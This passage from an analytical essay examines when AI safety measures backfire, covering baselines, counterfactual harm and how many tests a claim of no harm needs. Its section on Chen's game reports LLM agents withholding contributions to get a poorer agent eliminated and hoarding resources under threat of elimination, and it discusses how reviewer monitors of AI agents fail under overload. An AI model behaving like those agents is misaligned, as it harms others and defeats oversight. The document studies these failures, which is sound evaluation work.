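| Chance of failure within ten years | 89% | 40% |
| Average damage if failure occurs in that time | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Expected damage over ten years | 3.4 | 2.0 |
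| Expected damage if the risk never ends | 5 | 20 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure quadruples the expected damage, as in the argument. If the danger passes after ten years, because developers have solved the problem or retired the system, the same measure cuts the expected damage by about 40%. With these numbers, the measure reduces expected damage if the danger lasts up to sixteen years and increases it if the danger lasts longer. How long the danger lasts is an ordinary uncertain parameter, and the argument assumes its most unfavourable value.

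Getting Worse can be false even if failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but lowers the total number of deaths. This is an objection to Getting Worse, not to Comparison as Cappelen and colleagues class it, because the first attack is bigger but the outcome is not worse. They reply that with AI we can't be sure which disasters will come, and that an early disaster might prevent a later one. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it leaves them without a general reason to rank outcomes by the first failure.

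The argument therefore implies that a safety measure backfires when it extends the time during which danger grows without doing enough to make failure avoidable or less severe. Whether real measures do this is an empirical question, and Cappelen and colleagues offer no data on it.

### Five rules and seven populations of agents

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) measured how real language models respond to different rules. In each game, three AI agents hold unequal resources totaling 12 and have up to three rounds to raise a common fund to a set threshold. If the fund is still short at the end, the game eliminates all three. The rule determines what happens after an earlier unsuccessful round. In a real deployment, elimination might mean shutting an agent down or cutting its budget.

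Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds to make 228 contexts. In each context, Chen ran five rules with seven populations of agents, each population based on a different model. The average shares of agents eliminated across the 33,924 games were as follows.

| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
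| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | **9%** |
| GPT-5.1 | **23%** | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | **0%** | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | **0%** | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | **0%** | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | **0%** | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **0%** | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

No rule was safest for every population. Eliminating nobody until the end was safest for six of the seven, but for Gemini 3 Pro it was the second most dangerous. Eliminating the richest was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four others. Within each population, changing only the rule moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points.

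The agents' stated reasoning helps explain these results. When the rule threatened the poorest agent, others sometimes held back their contributions to get that agent eliminated. When the rule threatened the richest, agents tried to avoid finishing richest instead of filling the fund. Under the voting rule, GPT-5.1 agents hoarded resources to bargain with, and in the games that failed, their first-round contributions came to only 5% of the threshold. Eliminating the poorest was never clearly the safest rule for any of the seven populations in any of the 228 contexts.

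### What Chen's comparison leaves out

Chen compares the rules with one another and with a *reference policy*. This policy is a simulation in which agents play the most cooperative stable strategy available under each rule but choose at random 10% of the time. There is no version of the game without a rule, so the results do not directly show whether any rule backfires.

The rule that eliminates nobody until the end comes closest to a baseline, because it adds no penalty between rounds. Chen doesn't use it as a baseline, but the table allows the comparison. Adding one of the other four rules leads to more eliminations in 25 of the 28 combinations of rule and population, and to fewer in three, all with Gemini 3 Pro. If penalties for falling short count as a safety measure, they backfired for nearly every population tested. This evidence is at best suggestive, because the game still eliminates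 everyone who fails at the end and each figure is an average over 228 contexts, some of which may show the opposite effect.

Relative to the reference policy, however, random elimination scores best in all seven populations, even though it does not have the lowest share of eliminations in any of them. It scores well because the reference policy does so badly under it, with 79% of agents eliminated. This comparison measures whether agents choose well among the outcomes a rule allows, not whether the rule is safe.

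A follow-up experiment comes closer to the form of B. Chen used GPT-5.1, the population that most often exploited a named target, and deleted the sentence that told agents whom the rule would eliminate, without changing the payoffs. In single-round games under the rule against the poorest, the share in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Over three rounds the share was 65%, because agents worked out the rule from the first elimination. Even then, the total share of agents eliminated was 17 percentage points lower than with the sentence.

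The same deletion did harm under the rule against the richest. It raised eliminations by 29 points over three rounds, because the richest agent was no longer told that it had to fill the fund to save itself. The intervention here is the deletion, and the baseline is the same game with the sentence left in. The sign of B depends on which rule is in force, so an evaluator who tested the deletion only under the rule against the poorest would have recommended it.

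The tests used real models in an artificial game where the agents can't communicate. The follow-up covered one model, 17 contexts and 952 games. Chen warns that newer models may behave differently and recommends repeating the tests after any change of model, prompt or rule.

### Reviewers with too much to check

Nobody has to act strategically for a measure to backfire. The AI reviewer's catch rate can fall simply because there is too much to review. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, the chance of stopping a dangerous action at the nth review is

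max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, that chance falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th, and from the 65th onwards the reviewer stops only one dangerous action in five.

Turan used a language model and some fixed rules to score the risk of each of 125 actions, then varied the score at which an action went to the reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

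| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Up to the best share, extra reviews catch actions that would otherwise have gone ahead unchecked, but after that they mostly tire the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, one harmless action at the front of a long queue pushes every later action back one place, and those later actions together lose 0.8 of a successful review. Since two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, that one unnecessary review lets through about half a dangerous action.

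Whether this counts as backfiring depends on the baseline. With no reviewer, every dangerous action would go through. Reviewing every action stops 43% of the dangerous ones at a capacity of 25, so full review is still safer than none. But if a company already reviews 64% of actions, reviewing the rest would backfire, because the share of dangerous actions it stops would fall from 58% to 43%.

The scores came from a real guard, but the reviewer's fatigue is assumed, and real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. Testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code caught less as a session went on, but the study did not vary the share of actions sent for review, so it can't show what share is best or whether it is below 100%.

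People can also disagree about which actions count as dangerous. Turan labelled them himself. When he had a language model label the same 125 actions in three different roles, it labelled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. By the pragmatic reviewer's standard, far more of the reviews would be unnecessary.

### When two scores disagree

Whether a measure appears to help or harm sometimes depends on how the evaluator scores the outcome. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading language models on 1,535 invented scenarios about risks such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario is structured as one of six simple two-player games. In 39% of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both players together. Changing the games, for example by adding a mediator, improved the results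 by up to 31%.

Their largest group of scenarios uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Both states do better if both limit than if both accelerate, but each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Mutual acceleration is therefore the *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

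An evaluator could score a model by how often it chooses the action with the highest total welfare, or by how often it chooses the equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues point out that these scores diverge by design in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so any mechanism that persuades both sides to limit without changing the payoffs must raise the welfare score and lower the equilibrium score. The choice of score also reverses rankings. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the welfare-maximising action in 98% of these scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, so Grok would rank above Claude on the equilibrium score.

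The welfare score is better than the equilibrium score for judging harm, because an equilibrium can be terrible for everyone. But the equilibrium score points to a way that harm can depend on deployment conditions. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both limit and 1 if both accelerate, while an agent that limits alone gets 0. If both use a mechanism that makes them limit, each gains 2. But an agent that limits while its rival accelerates gets 0 instead of 1, so the mechanism harms that agent. Cobben and colleagues report results for models playing copies of themselves, where this problem is least likely to appear.

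Whether a safety measure backfires can also depend on how welfare is scored. Cobben and colleagues compared total welfare with two alternatives, one of which counts only the worse-off player's welfare. The best outcomes were the same under all three in 90% of scenarios, and every exception was in the game of Chicken. In the ordinary version of that game described earlier, the total is 6 whether both drivers swerve or only one does, but the worse-off driver gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if only one does. A safety measure that moved the drivers from both swerving to only one swerving would have a B of zero on total welfare and −2 on the worse-off driver's welfare.

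A maximum improvement of 31% also doesn't show whether any mechanism does harm, because it describes only the best result and a harm region consists of the worst ones. To find that region, an evaluator would need the change each mechanism produces in each type of game, preferably against different opponents.

### Rare corners or a common problem

The evidence for backfiring is of very different kinds, and only some of it compares a measure with its absence.

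| Cause | Source | What produced the result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others respond to the measure | Laufer and colleagues | A mathematical model | A minimum standard with none |
| Others respond to the measure | Chen | Real language models in an artificial game | A rule with and without its target named |
| Failure comes later and is worse | Cappelen and colleagues | An argument from premises | Safety measures with none |
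| Reviewers have too much to check | Turan | A real guard and a simulated reviewer | More review with less |
| The score changes the sign | Cobben and colleagues | Real language models in invented scenarios | One score with another |

None of these sources sampled real deployments, so nobody yet knows what share of safety measures backfire, or over how much of the range of conditions and parameters they do so. In the regulation game, only about 6% of the possible minimums lower safety, while Chen's agents did worse with penalties between rounds in 25 of 28 combinations. Neither figure shows whether backfiring is rare or common in practice, because each depends on which rules and ranges the researchers chose to include.

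In these cases, a safety measure backfires where somebody can gain by relying on it, where it uses up limited attention, or where danger grows during the delay it creates. An evaluator can often tell in advance whether one of these conditions holds, and can place more test points where one does. The causes also call for different remedies. A regulator can raise a minimum standard that is too low, but a company with an exhausted reviewer needs to ask for fewer reviews.

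A test run in the right place can still miss the harm if it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. In the regulation game, an evaluator who kept the developer's investment at 0.25 would find that a minimum of 0.4 changes nothing and would report a B of zero. The true value is −0.10, which the evaluator would find only by letting the developer respond.

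## Which baseline, and harm to whom?

Whether a safety measure is an improvement depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If 2% of the AI agent's actions are harmful, the reviewer stops 80% of those, and each one that goes through does the usual 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 0.4 units per action. That can be better than one alternative and worse than another.

| What the company would otherwise have done | Expected damage | Change with the reviewed agent |
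|---|---|---|
| Run the agent without a reviewer | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Keep a reviewer who stops 50% of harmful actions | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Keep a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Not use the agent | 0 | +0.4 |

The last row assumes that staff who do the same work by hand never make a damaging mistake. If they caused 0.5 units of damage per action, the reviewed agent would be slightly safer than them.

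A company deciding whether to use the agent at all should compare using it with not using it, and a company replacing one reviewer with another should compare the new reviewer with the current one. A vendor could truthfully say that its reviewer removes 80% of the damage that would occur with no reviewer, while a customer who switched to it from one that removed 90% suffered twice as much damage as before.

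The comparison with the unreviewed agent also makes dangerous products look safer than they are. If 5% of the agent's actions were harmful, the reviewer would remove 4 units of damage per action instead of 1.6, but 1 unit would remain instead of 0.4. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting both the damage removed and the damage that remains.

### Who loses under each baseline

The choice of baseline also changes who can say the measure harmed them. Suppose the agent's work is worth 1 unit per action to its users, and all the damage falls on outsiders, such as people whose data the agent leaks. The users also lose about 0.2 units per action because of the reviewer.

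| | Users | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent without a reviewer | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Agent with a reviewer | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Adding the reviewer to the agent makes users worse off and outsiders better off. If the baseline is instead no agent at all, the reviewed agent makes users better off and outsiders worse off. The total improves in both comparisons, so an evaluator who looks only at the total would find no harm in either. Anyone who requires consent would object more strongly in the second case, because the users' gains come with harm to outsiders who never agreed to the agent.

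### Measures that make deployment more likely

Comparing the agent with and without a reviewer assumes the agent is released either way. But a company may release a system only because a safety measure has made the risk look acceptable. The outcome without the measure then includes the possibility that nobody uses the system.

Let r₀ be the probability that the company releases the agent if no reviewer is available, and r₁ the probability if one is. The expected damage per planned action is 2.0r₀ without the reviewer and 0.4r₁ with it, so the reviewer increases expected damage if r₁ is more than five times r₀. In general, a reviewer with catch rate t increases expected damage if r₁ is more than 1/(1 − t) times r₀, however dangerous the agent is.

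If the reviewer raises the chance of release from 10% to 90%, the expected damage rises from 0.20 to 0.36, even though the reviewer stops four-fifths of harmful actions. The total outcome still improves, from −0.10 to +0.36, because people are much more likely to get a useful agent. But outsiders would have been safer if the reviewer had never been invented. The reviewer can't increase the expected damage if the chance of release without it was already above 20%.

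Likewise, in the example based on Clymer and colleagues' misuse model, a developer can't take credit for the 74 units of damage that the safeguards prevent and also say that it would never have released the assistant without them.

### A guarantee measured against withholding the answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines safety against a baseline close to no deployment. It proposes an AI system, the Predictor, that estimates how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. Its designers specify a harmful event H. Before the system gives an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability P of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(P/(1 − P)), by a threshold α or more.

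Many small increases can add up, so Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold for the whole deployment. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than this threshold, compared with withholding every answer. Under assumptions about the training process, they prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The probabilities of H are what an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data, so the guarantee does not cover dangers that can't be inferred from that data.

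With this baseline, the designers don't have to show that the world would be safe without the system. But a limit on log-odds allows larger absolute increases where H is already likely. With α at 0.69, the guardrail can release an answer that almost doubles the odds of H, which could raise its probability from 0.1% to nearly 0.2%, or from 10% to about 18%.

The baseline also has to be safe. Suppose a hospital uses the system to warn of dangerous drug combinations, and 20 patients a year would be injured if it never gave a warning. A Predictor that misses every dangerous combination would leave those 20 injuries unchanged, so it would not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding has its own risks need separate analysis. For an agent that takes actions, the designers would have to choose a cautious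 default action instead.

### Harm to an individual

People who agree on the baseline may still disagree about whether improving the average is enough. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
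|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by the treatment | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so B is the same for both. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

They define *counterfactual harm* as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, counting zero if the person would have been no better off. If U is how well the person does and U_d is how well they would have done under the default,

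expected harm = E[max(0, U_d − U)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U − U_d)]

Expected benefit minus expected harm is E[U − U_d], which is B when the default is the baseline. B is therefore the same for a measure that helps 30% and harms nobody as for one that helps 40% and harms 10%. An evaluator who prefers the first can multiply harm by 1 + λ, where λ measures aversion to harm. With λ = 2, the first measure scores 30 and the second scores 40 − 3 × 10 = 10.

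Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because it treats the variance of Alice's original investment as if it had caused it. Instead, it multiplies or cancels the investment, depending on how heavily it penalises variance. An assistant that penalises harm compares each outcome with what Alice would have received anyway, so it counts no harm from the trade. With these figures, it makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12.

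The default matters as much here as it does for B, and Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision.

### What a trial can show about individual harm

The *fraction negatively affected* is the probability that a person does worse with an intervention than they would have done without it. It measures the share of people harmed, whereas counterfactual harm also measures how much each of them loses.

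Suppose a randomised trial finds that 90% of people fare well without a measure and 95% with it. Let h be the share who fare well only without the measure, and so are worse off with it. The other shares follow from h and the trial's two figures.

| | Share of people | If h = 0 | If h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare well either way | 90% − h | 90% | 85% |
| Fare well only with the measure | 5% + h | 5% | 10% |
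| Fare well only without it | h | 0% | 5% |
| Fare badly either way | 5% − h | 5% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 5%. A larger trial would measure the 90% and 95% more precisely, but it couldn't distinguish the last two columns because both predict exactly those results.

More generally, if a share s₀ fares well without the measure and s₁ with it,

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ h ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

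The upper limit holds because everyone the measure harms would fare well without it and fares badly with it. If a measure raises the share who fare well from 99% to 99.5%, only 0.5% of people fare badly with it, so it harms at most 0.5%.

The limits are much wider when good and bad outcomes are both common. Yan and colleagues cite a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients who received a new drug with chemotherapy had severe side effects, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. The share of patients who had severe side effects with the new drug but would have avoided them without it could be anything from 1.4% to 34.2%.

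Dividing people into groups can narrow the limits on h. Suppose the first trial consists of two equally large groups. In one, the measure lowers the share who fare well from 100% to 90%. In the other, it raises the share from 80% to 100%. The overall figures are still 90% and 95%, but the measure must harm 10% of the first group and nobody in the second, so h is exactly 5%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest limits that such information allows and warns against replacing them with a single false figure.

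### The drug that saves some men and kills others

Statisticians disagree about whether this hidden harm should affect decisions. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that it should, using the example of an invented drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. The trial alone shows only that the drug kills between 0 and 21% of the patients who take it.

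Mueller and Pearl then add a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In both sexes, 70% took it. Among men, 70% survived whether they took it or not. Among women, 27% of those who took it survived, compared with 70% of those who avoided it.

The trial and the survey together determine how many men the drug kills. In the survey, 70% of men chose the drug and 70% of those men survived, which is 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% of men would also survive if every man took the drug, so none of the men who avoided it would have survived on it. Of the men who avoided it, 70% survived, which is 21% of all men. In the trial, 21% also survived without the drug, so none of the men who chose it would have survived without it. The same reasoning works for women.

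| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose the drug | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% |

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while it saves about 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women can take the drug without hesitation but men have serious reason to worry.

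This assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that people respond to the drug the same way whether they choose it or receive it in a trial. The calculation also depends on unusual figures. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows that data can determine the exact amount of individual harm only if some outcomes are certain. In this case, all the men who would avoid the drug would die if they took it.

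### Deaths caused and deaths overall

Dawid and Senn call the use of individual harm in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Their main objection is that a doctor saves the most lives by always choosing the treatment with the higher expected survival, given what the doctor knows about the patient. For example, with λ = 2, a harm-averse doctor who knew nothing else about the men would withhold the drug, because its benefit to them of 49% is less than three times its harm of 21%. As a result, 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%.

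In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) raise the same concern about excess deaths but say they aren't promoting either approach. They add that patients almost never learn whether a treatment saved or killed them, so nobody can check directly how well a policy avoids individual harm. They contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*, which occurs when a treatment worsens the expected outcome for patients who share all the relevant features known at the time of the decision. This is closer to the standard of care in medicine, under which a doctor may use a treatment that does as well as another in trials even if it is worse for some patients whom nobody can identify.

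Mueller and Pearl replied that only counterfactual reasoning reveals the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that the danger also appears in group averages once men are divided by what they would have chosen. The drug lowers the risk of death by 70 percentage points among men who would take it and raises it by 70 points among men who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever a trial and a survey of the same population together show that a treatment harms some individuals, they also show that it harms, on average, the people who would choose it or those who would avoid it. The converse also holds.

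Knowing this, a doctor could simply ask each man what he would choose.

| Policy for men | Share who survive |
|---|---|
| No one takes the drug | 21% |
| Everyone takes it | 49% |
| Each man does what he would have chosen | 70% |

Both camps can support the last policy, because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived and also saves the most lives. Mueller and Pearl are right that the drug's average effect hides something valuable, but the value comes from finding out who is at risk. If nobody can find that out, refusing the drug to all men only leads to more deaths. One could still refuse it on the grounds that a death a doctor causes is worse than a death from disease, but the data cannot support or refute that moral claim.

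### Deciding when the amount of harm is unknown

An evaluator who gives harm extra weight doesn't always need to know exactly how much there is. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study the rule of treating when benefit exceeds 1 + λ times harm. Benefit is harm plus the average effect, so the rule is equivalent to treating when

harm < average effect / λ

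In the trial where 90% do well without the measure and 95% with it, the average effect is 5 points and harm is at most 5%. The measure therefore passes for any λ below 1. With λ = 2 it passes only if harm is below 2.5%, which we can't tell from the trial.

The evaluator then needs another rule, and the choice of rule can decide the result. If λ is 1.5, the measure's score is between −2.5 and +5 points. An evaluator using minimax regret adopts the measure because the possible gain exceeds the possible loss, but one who looks only at the worst case rejects it. Sarvet and Stensrud regard this extra choice as a disadvantage of using counterfactual harm.

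Watson and Beckers narrow the range by assuming that the treatment doesn't lower any patient's chance of recovery, whatever their unmeasured traits. They combine the disputed trial with a new set of invented survey data. With λ = 2, the rule recommends treatment only if harm is below 14%. The assumption lowers the upper bound on harm from 16% to 11.5%, so the rule recommends treatment. Data can contradict the assumption but can't prove it.

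Watson and Beckers treat some outcomes as chance events that no hidden fact about the patient determines, so a treatment could harm 11.5% of patients without lowering anyone's chance of recovery. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of faring well, with or without a safety measure. If the two outcomes are independent, 90% × 10% = 9% of people would fare badly with the measure but would have fared well without it, purely by luck. Watson and Beckers note that a λ chosen for a deterministic world is too strict when harm includes this kind of bad luck.

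Tests of AI agents raise the same problem, because an agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. Suppose an evaluator compares runs with and without a measure that has no effect. The measure appears to harm no runs if both versions use the same random draws, but 9% of runs if the draws are independent. The average effect is zero either way. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether two runs with different random draws count as the same individual before counting how many individuals were harmed.

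### Harm along one path or at one step

A measure that leaves everyone as well off as before can still do harm through one of its effects. Yan and colleagues separate a treatment's direct effect from its effect through something else it changes, such as a drug's side effects. In their example, 1 is a good outcome, 0 is a bad one, and the two groups are the same size.

| | Without treatment | Direct effect only | Both effects |
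|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody is worse off overall, but the direct effect harms everyone in group 1, and the indirect effect then harms everyone in group 2. These separate harms matter when designers change a measure. Suppose approval prompts block some useful actions but also lead users to write clearer instructions. A redesign that removed the incentive to write clearly could harm users whom the original prompts had left no worse off. Even a randomised trial can't reveal the exact share of people harmed along each path, because nobody experiences the treatment while its side effects stay as they would have been without it. Yan and colleagues therefore derive limits on the share harmed along each path and narrow them using known characteristics, as Kallus does for the overall effect.

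Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a series of decisions. They train a system to maximise its expected outcome minus a penalty of β times the *harm rate*, the probability that an action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 and harms half the patients at each step. Replacing the second surgery with medication lowers the total to 29 but prevents two instances of harm, which is worthwhile if β is above 0.5.

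To calculate the harm rate, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation between a person's outcomes under each action. This correlation can't be estimated from the data, and it greatly affects the harm rate. Suppose an action improves the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under each action are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% if the correlation is zero, 31% if it is 0.5 and 13% if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. Their harm rate also compares only immediate outcomes, so it wouldn't count the harm from an action that helps a patient today but leaves them in a worse state tomorrow.

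In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an evaluator can't tell from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system believes its decisions do. A developer who trains a system to avoid harm should therefore publish the default and the assumed correlation used in training.

### What a claim of no harm has to specify

The statement "the reviewer does no harm" is not testable until it specifies a baseline, an outcome, whose losses count, and whether it concerns averages or individuals. The evidence needed to test it depends on these choices.

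| Claim | Baseline | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No kind of deployment does worse on average | The same agent without a reviewer | One kind of deployment with a lower average outcome |
| The new reviewer lets through no more damage | The current reviewer | More damage per action after the change |
| Outsiders suffer no extra damage | No agent | More damage to outsiders than when people do the work by hand |
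| No individual user is worse off | The same agent without a reviewer | A group of users who do worse on average |

The last claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. By the formula for h, a trial can rule out individual harm only if nobody fares badly with the measure or nobody would have fared well without it. For most measures, an evaluator can at best claim that no identifiable group does worse on average, and report the largest share of individuals who might do worse. In the trial where 95% fare well with the measure, that share is 5%.

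## Can tests show that harm occurs nowhere?

Once an evaluator has fixed the baseline, the outcome and whose losses count, a single kind of deployment with a negative B refutes the claim that a measure does no harm anywhere. Confirming the claim is much harder, because it covers every point of the region and the evaluator can test only some of them.

### What a random sample proves

Suppose an evaluator draws N = 1,000 points at random from the region and finds that B is zero or more at all of them. Assume for now that each test gives the exact value of B. If the measure did harm in a share η of the region, each point would fall outside the harmful part with probability 1 − η, and all N points would fall outside it with probability (1 − η)^N. For η = 0.3%, this is just under 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the measure does harm in less than about 0.3% of the region.

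Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give the general rule. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the share is at most η, an evaluator needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

This formula does not depend on the number of variables, so 1,000 points give the same bound whether the region has two variables or fifty. Control engineers use such guarantees when a machine's properties are uncertain. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025), for example, applies one to the probability that a controller keeps such a machine stable.

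The bound limits the size of the harm region but not the loss inside it. If a harm region covers 0.1% of the whole, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 points fall in it. If B is −2,000 there and +1 everywhere else, the average of B is about −1. So even someone willing to weigh gains against losses can't rely on a clean sample unless they can limit the worst loss in some other way.

The 0.3% is also a share of whatever the evaluator sampled from, so it applies to real deployments only if the evaluator drew points in proportion to how often they occur there.

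The points must also be independent random draws. Placing them where harm seems likely is a better way to find harm, but it does not support the bound. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes testing AI systems in simulated futures. He encourages evaluators to oversample dangerous conditions when looking for failures, but warns that finding failures does not show that the failures are likely.

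If the evaluator finds harm and the designers change the measure, the new version must be tested on new points. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so each new version needs a larger sample. Under one schedule that Alamo and colleagues discuss, showing with 95% confidence over all attempts that the share of points with harm is at most 0.3% takes about 1,160 points for the first version, 1,630 for the second and 2,700 for the tenth.

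### Covering the gaps

To rule out harm between the tested points, an evaluator needs a limit on how fast B can change. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, study when a company should replace an AI model with an updated one, and consider blends of the two. In one of their examples, a blend with a share λ of the update has a benefit over the old model of

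λ(λ − 0.25)(λ − 0.75)

This is +0.010 at λ = 0.1 and +0.088 at λ = 0.9, but −0.031 at λ = 0.5. Someone who tested only the two outer blends would see a benefit at both. Someone who tested a finer grid would find this harmful range of λ, but could still miss a narrower one.

Suppose the evaluator knows that changing any one variable by a fraction f of its range changes B by at most f × s. Testing every combination of ten levels of six variables takes a million tests. If each level sits in the middle of its tenth of the range, every untested value is within a twentieth of the range of a tested one. But an untested point can differ by that much in all six variables at once, so B there can be lower than at the nearest tested point by up to 6 × s/20 = 0.3s. The million tests therefore prove that there is no harm only if B is at least 0.3s at every tested point. Lowering that threshold to 0.15s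 takes twenty levels of each variable, or 64 million tests.

The evaluator also needs a value for s. For the reviewer, it follows from the formula. But for agents built on language models, s may be unknown, and small changes can have large effects, as when Chen deleted one sentence from the agents' instructions. There is also no obvious scale for spacing out different wordings of an instruction.

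### When B is close to zero

So far each test has given the exact value of B, but real tests give estimates with some error. Suppose B is exactly zero at some point, and the evaluator passes the measure only if a one-sided 95% confidence limit for B lies above zero. The measure then passes 5% of the time, however many runs the evaluator does. If B is only slightly above zero, showing that it is positive can take more runs than anyone could carry out. Many measures have almost no effect under some conditions, so values of B this close to zero are common.

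The usual solution is to set a tolerance for loss beforehand and test whether the loss is smaller. Statisticians call this tolerance a *non-inferiority margin*, and choosing it is a value judgement. The measure passes if the lower confidence limit for B is greater than the negative of the margin.

People often use a much weaker check, which passes a measure if the test has not detected harm. Zhang and colleagues show how badly this check can fail, using a measure whose true loss is 0.20 when the margin is 0.05. They calculate the chance that the measure passes when the standard error is 0.10, and the other rows come from the same calculation.

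| Standard error of the test | Passes if no harm is detected | Passes a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 0.8% |

A developer can make a harmful measure more likely to pass the weaker check by running a smaller, noisier test. In the non-inferiority test, a measure whose loss exceeds the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a developer who wants a harmless measure to pass has a reason to collect more data.

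*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes between finding no detectable effect and showing equivalence. In one experiment, which had no equivalence margin, an interval that includes zero counts only as "no detectable effect". For another, the researchers had set a margin of two percentage points in either direction, and two methods count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within it.

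### How many runs a margin requires

Suppose 1% of runs end in harm both with and without the measure, and the evaluator wants to show that the measure raises this rate by less than half a percentage point. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, give a standard formula for comparing two success rates. Adapted to a non-inferiority test, it is

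n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2r(1 − r) / m²

where n is the number of runs in each arm (with the measure and without it), r is the harm rate and m the margin. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a measure whose loss equals the margin, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing a measure that changes nothing, z₂ is 0.842. The result is about 4,900 runs per arm. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would quadruple it.

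For 200 conditions, the evaluator needs about a million runs in each arm, or two million altogether. Testing 1,000 random points to the same standard would take nearly ten million.

Even two million runs are too few if the measure has to pass at every condition. A harmless measure with an 80% chance of passing at each condition has practically no chance of passing all 200 independent tests. The evaluator needs about 17,500 runs per arm at each condition, or seven million in total, to give it an 80% chance of passing them all.

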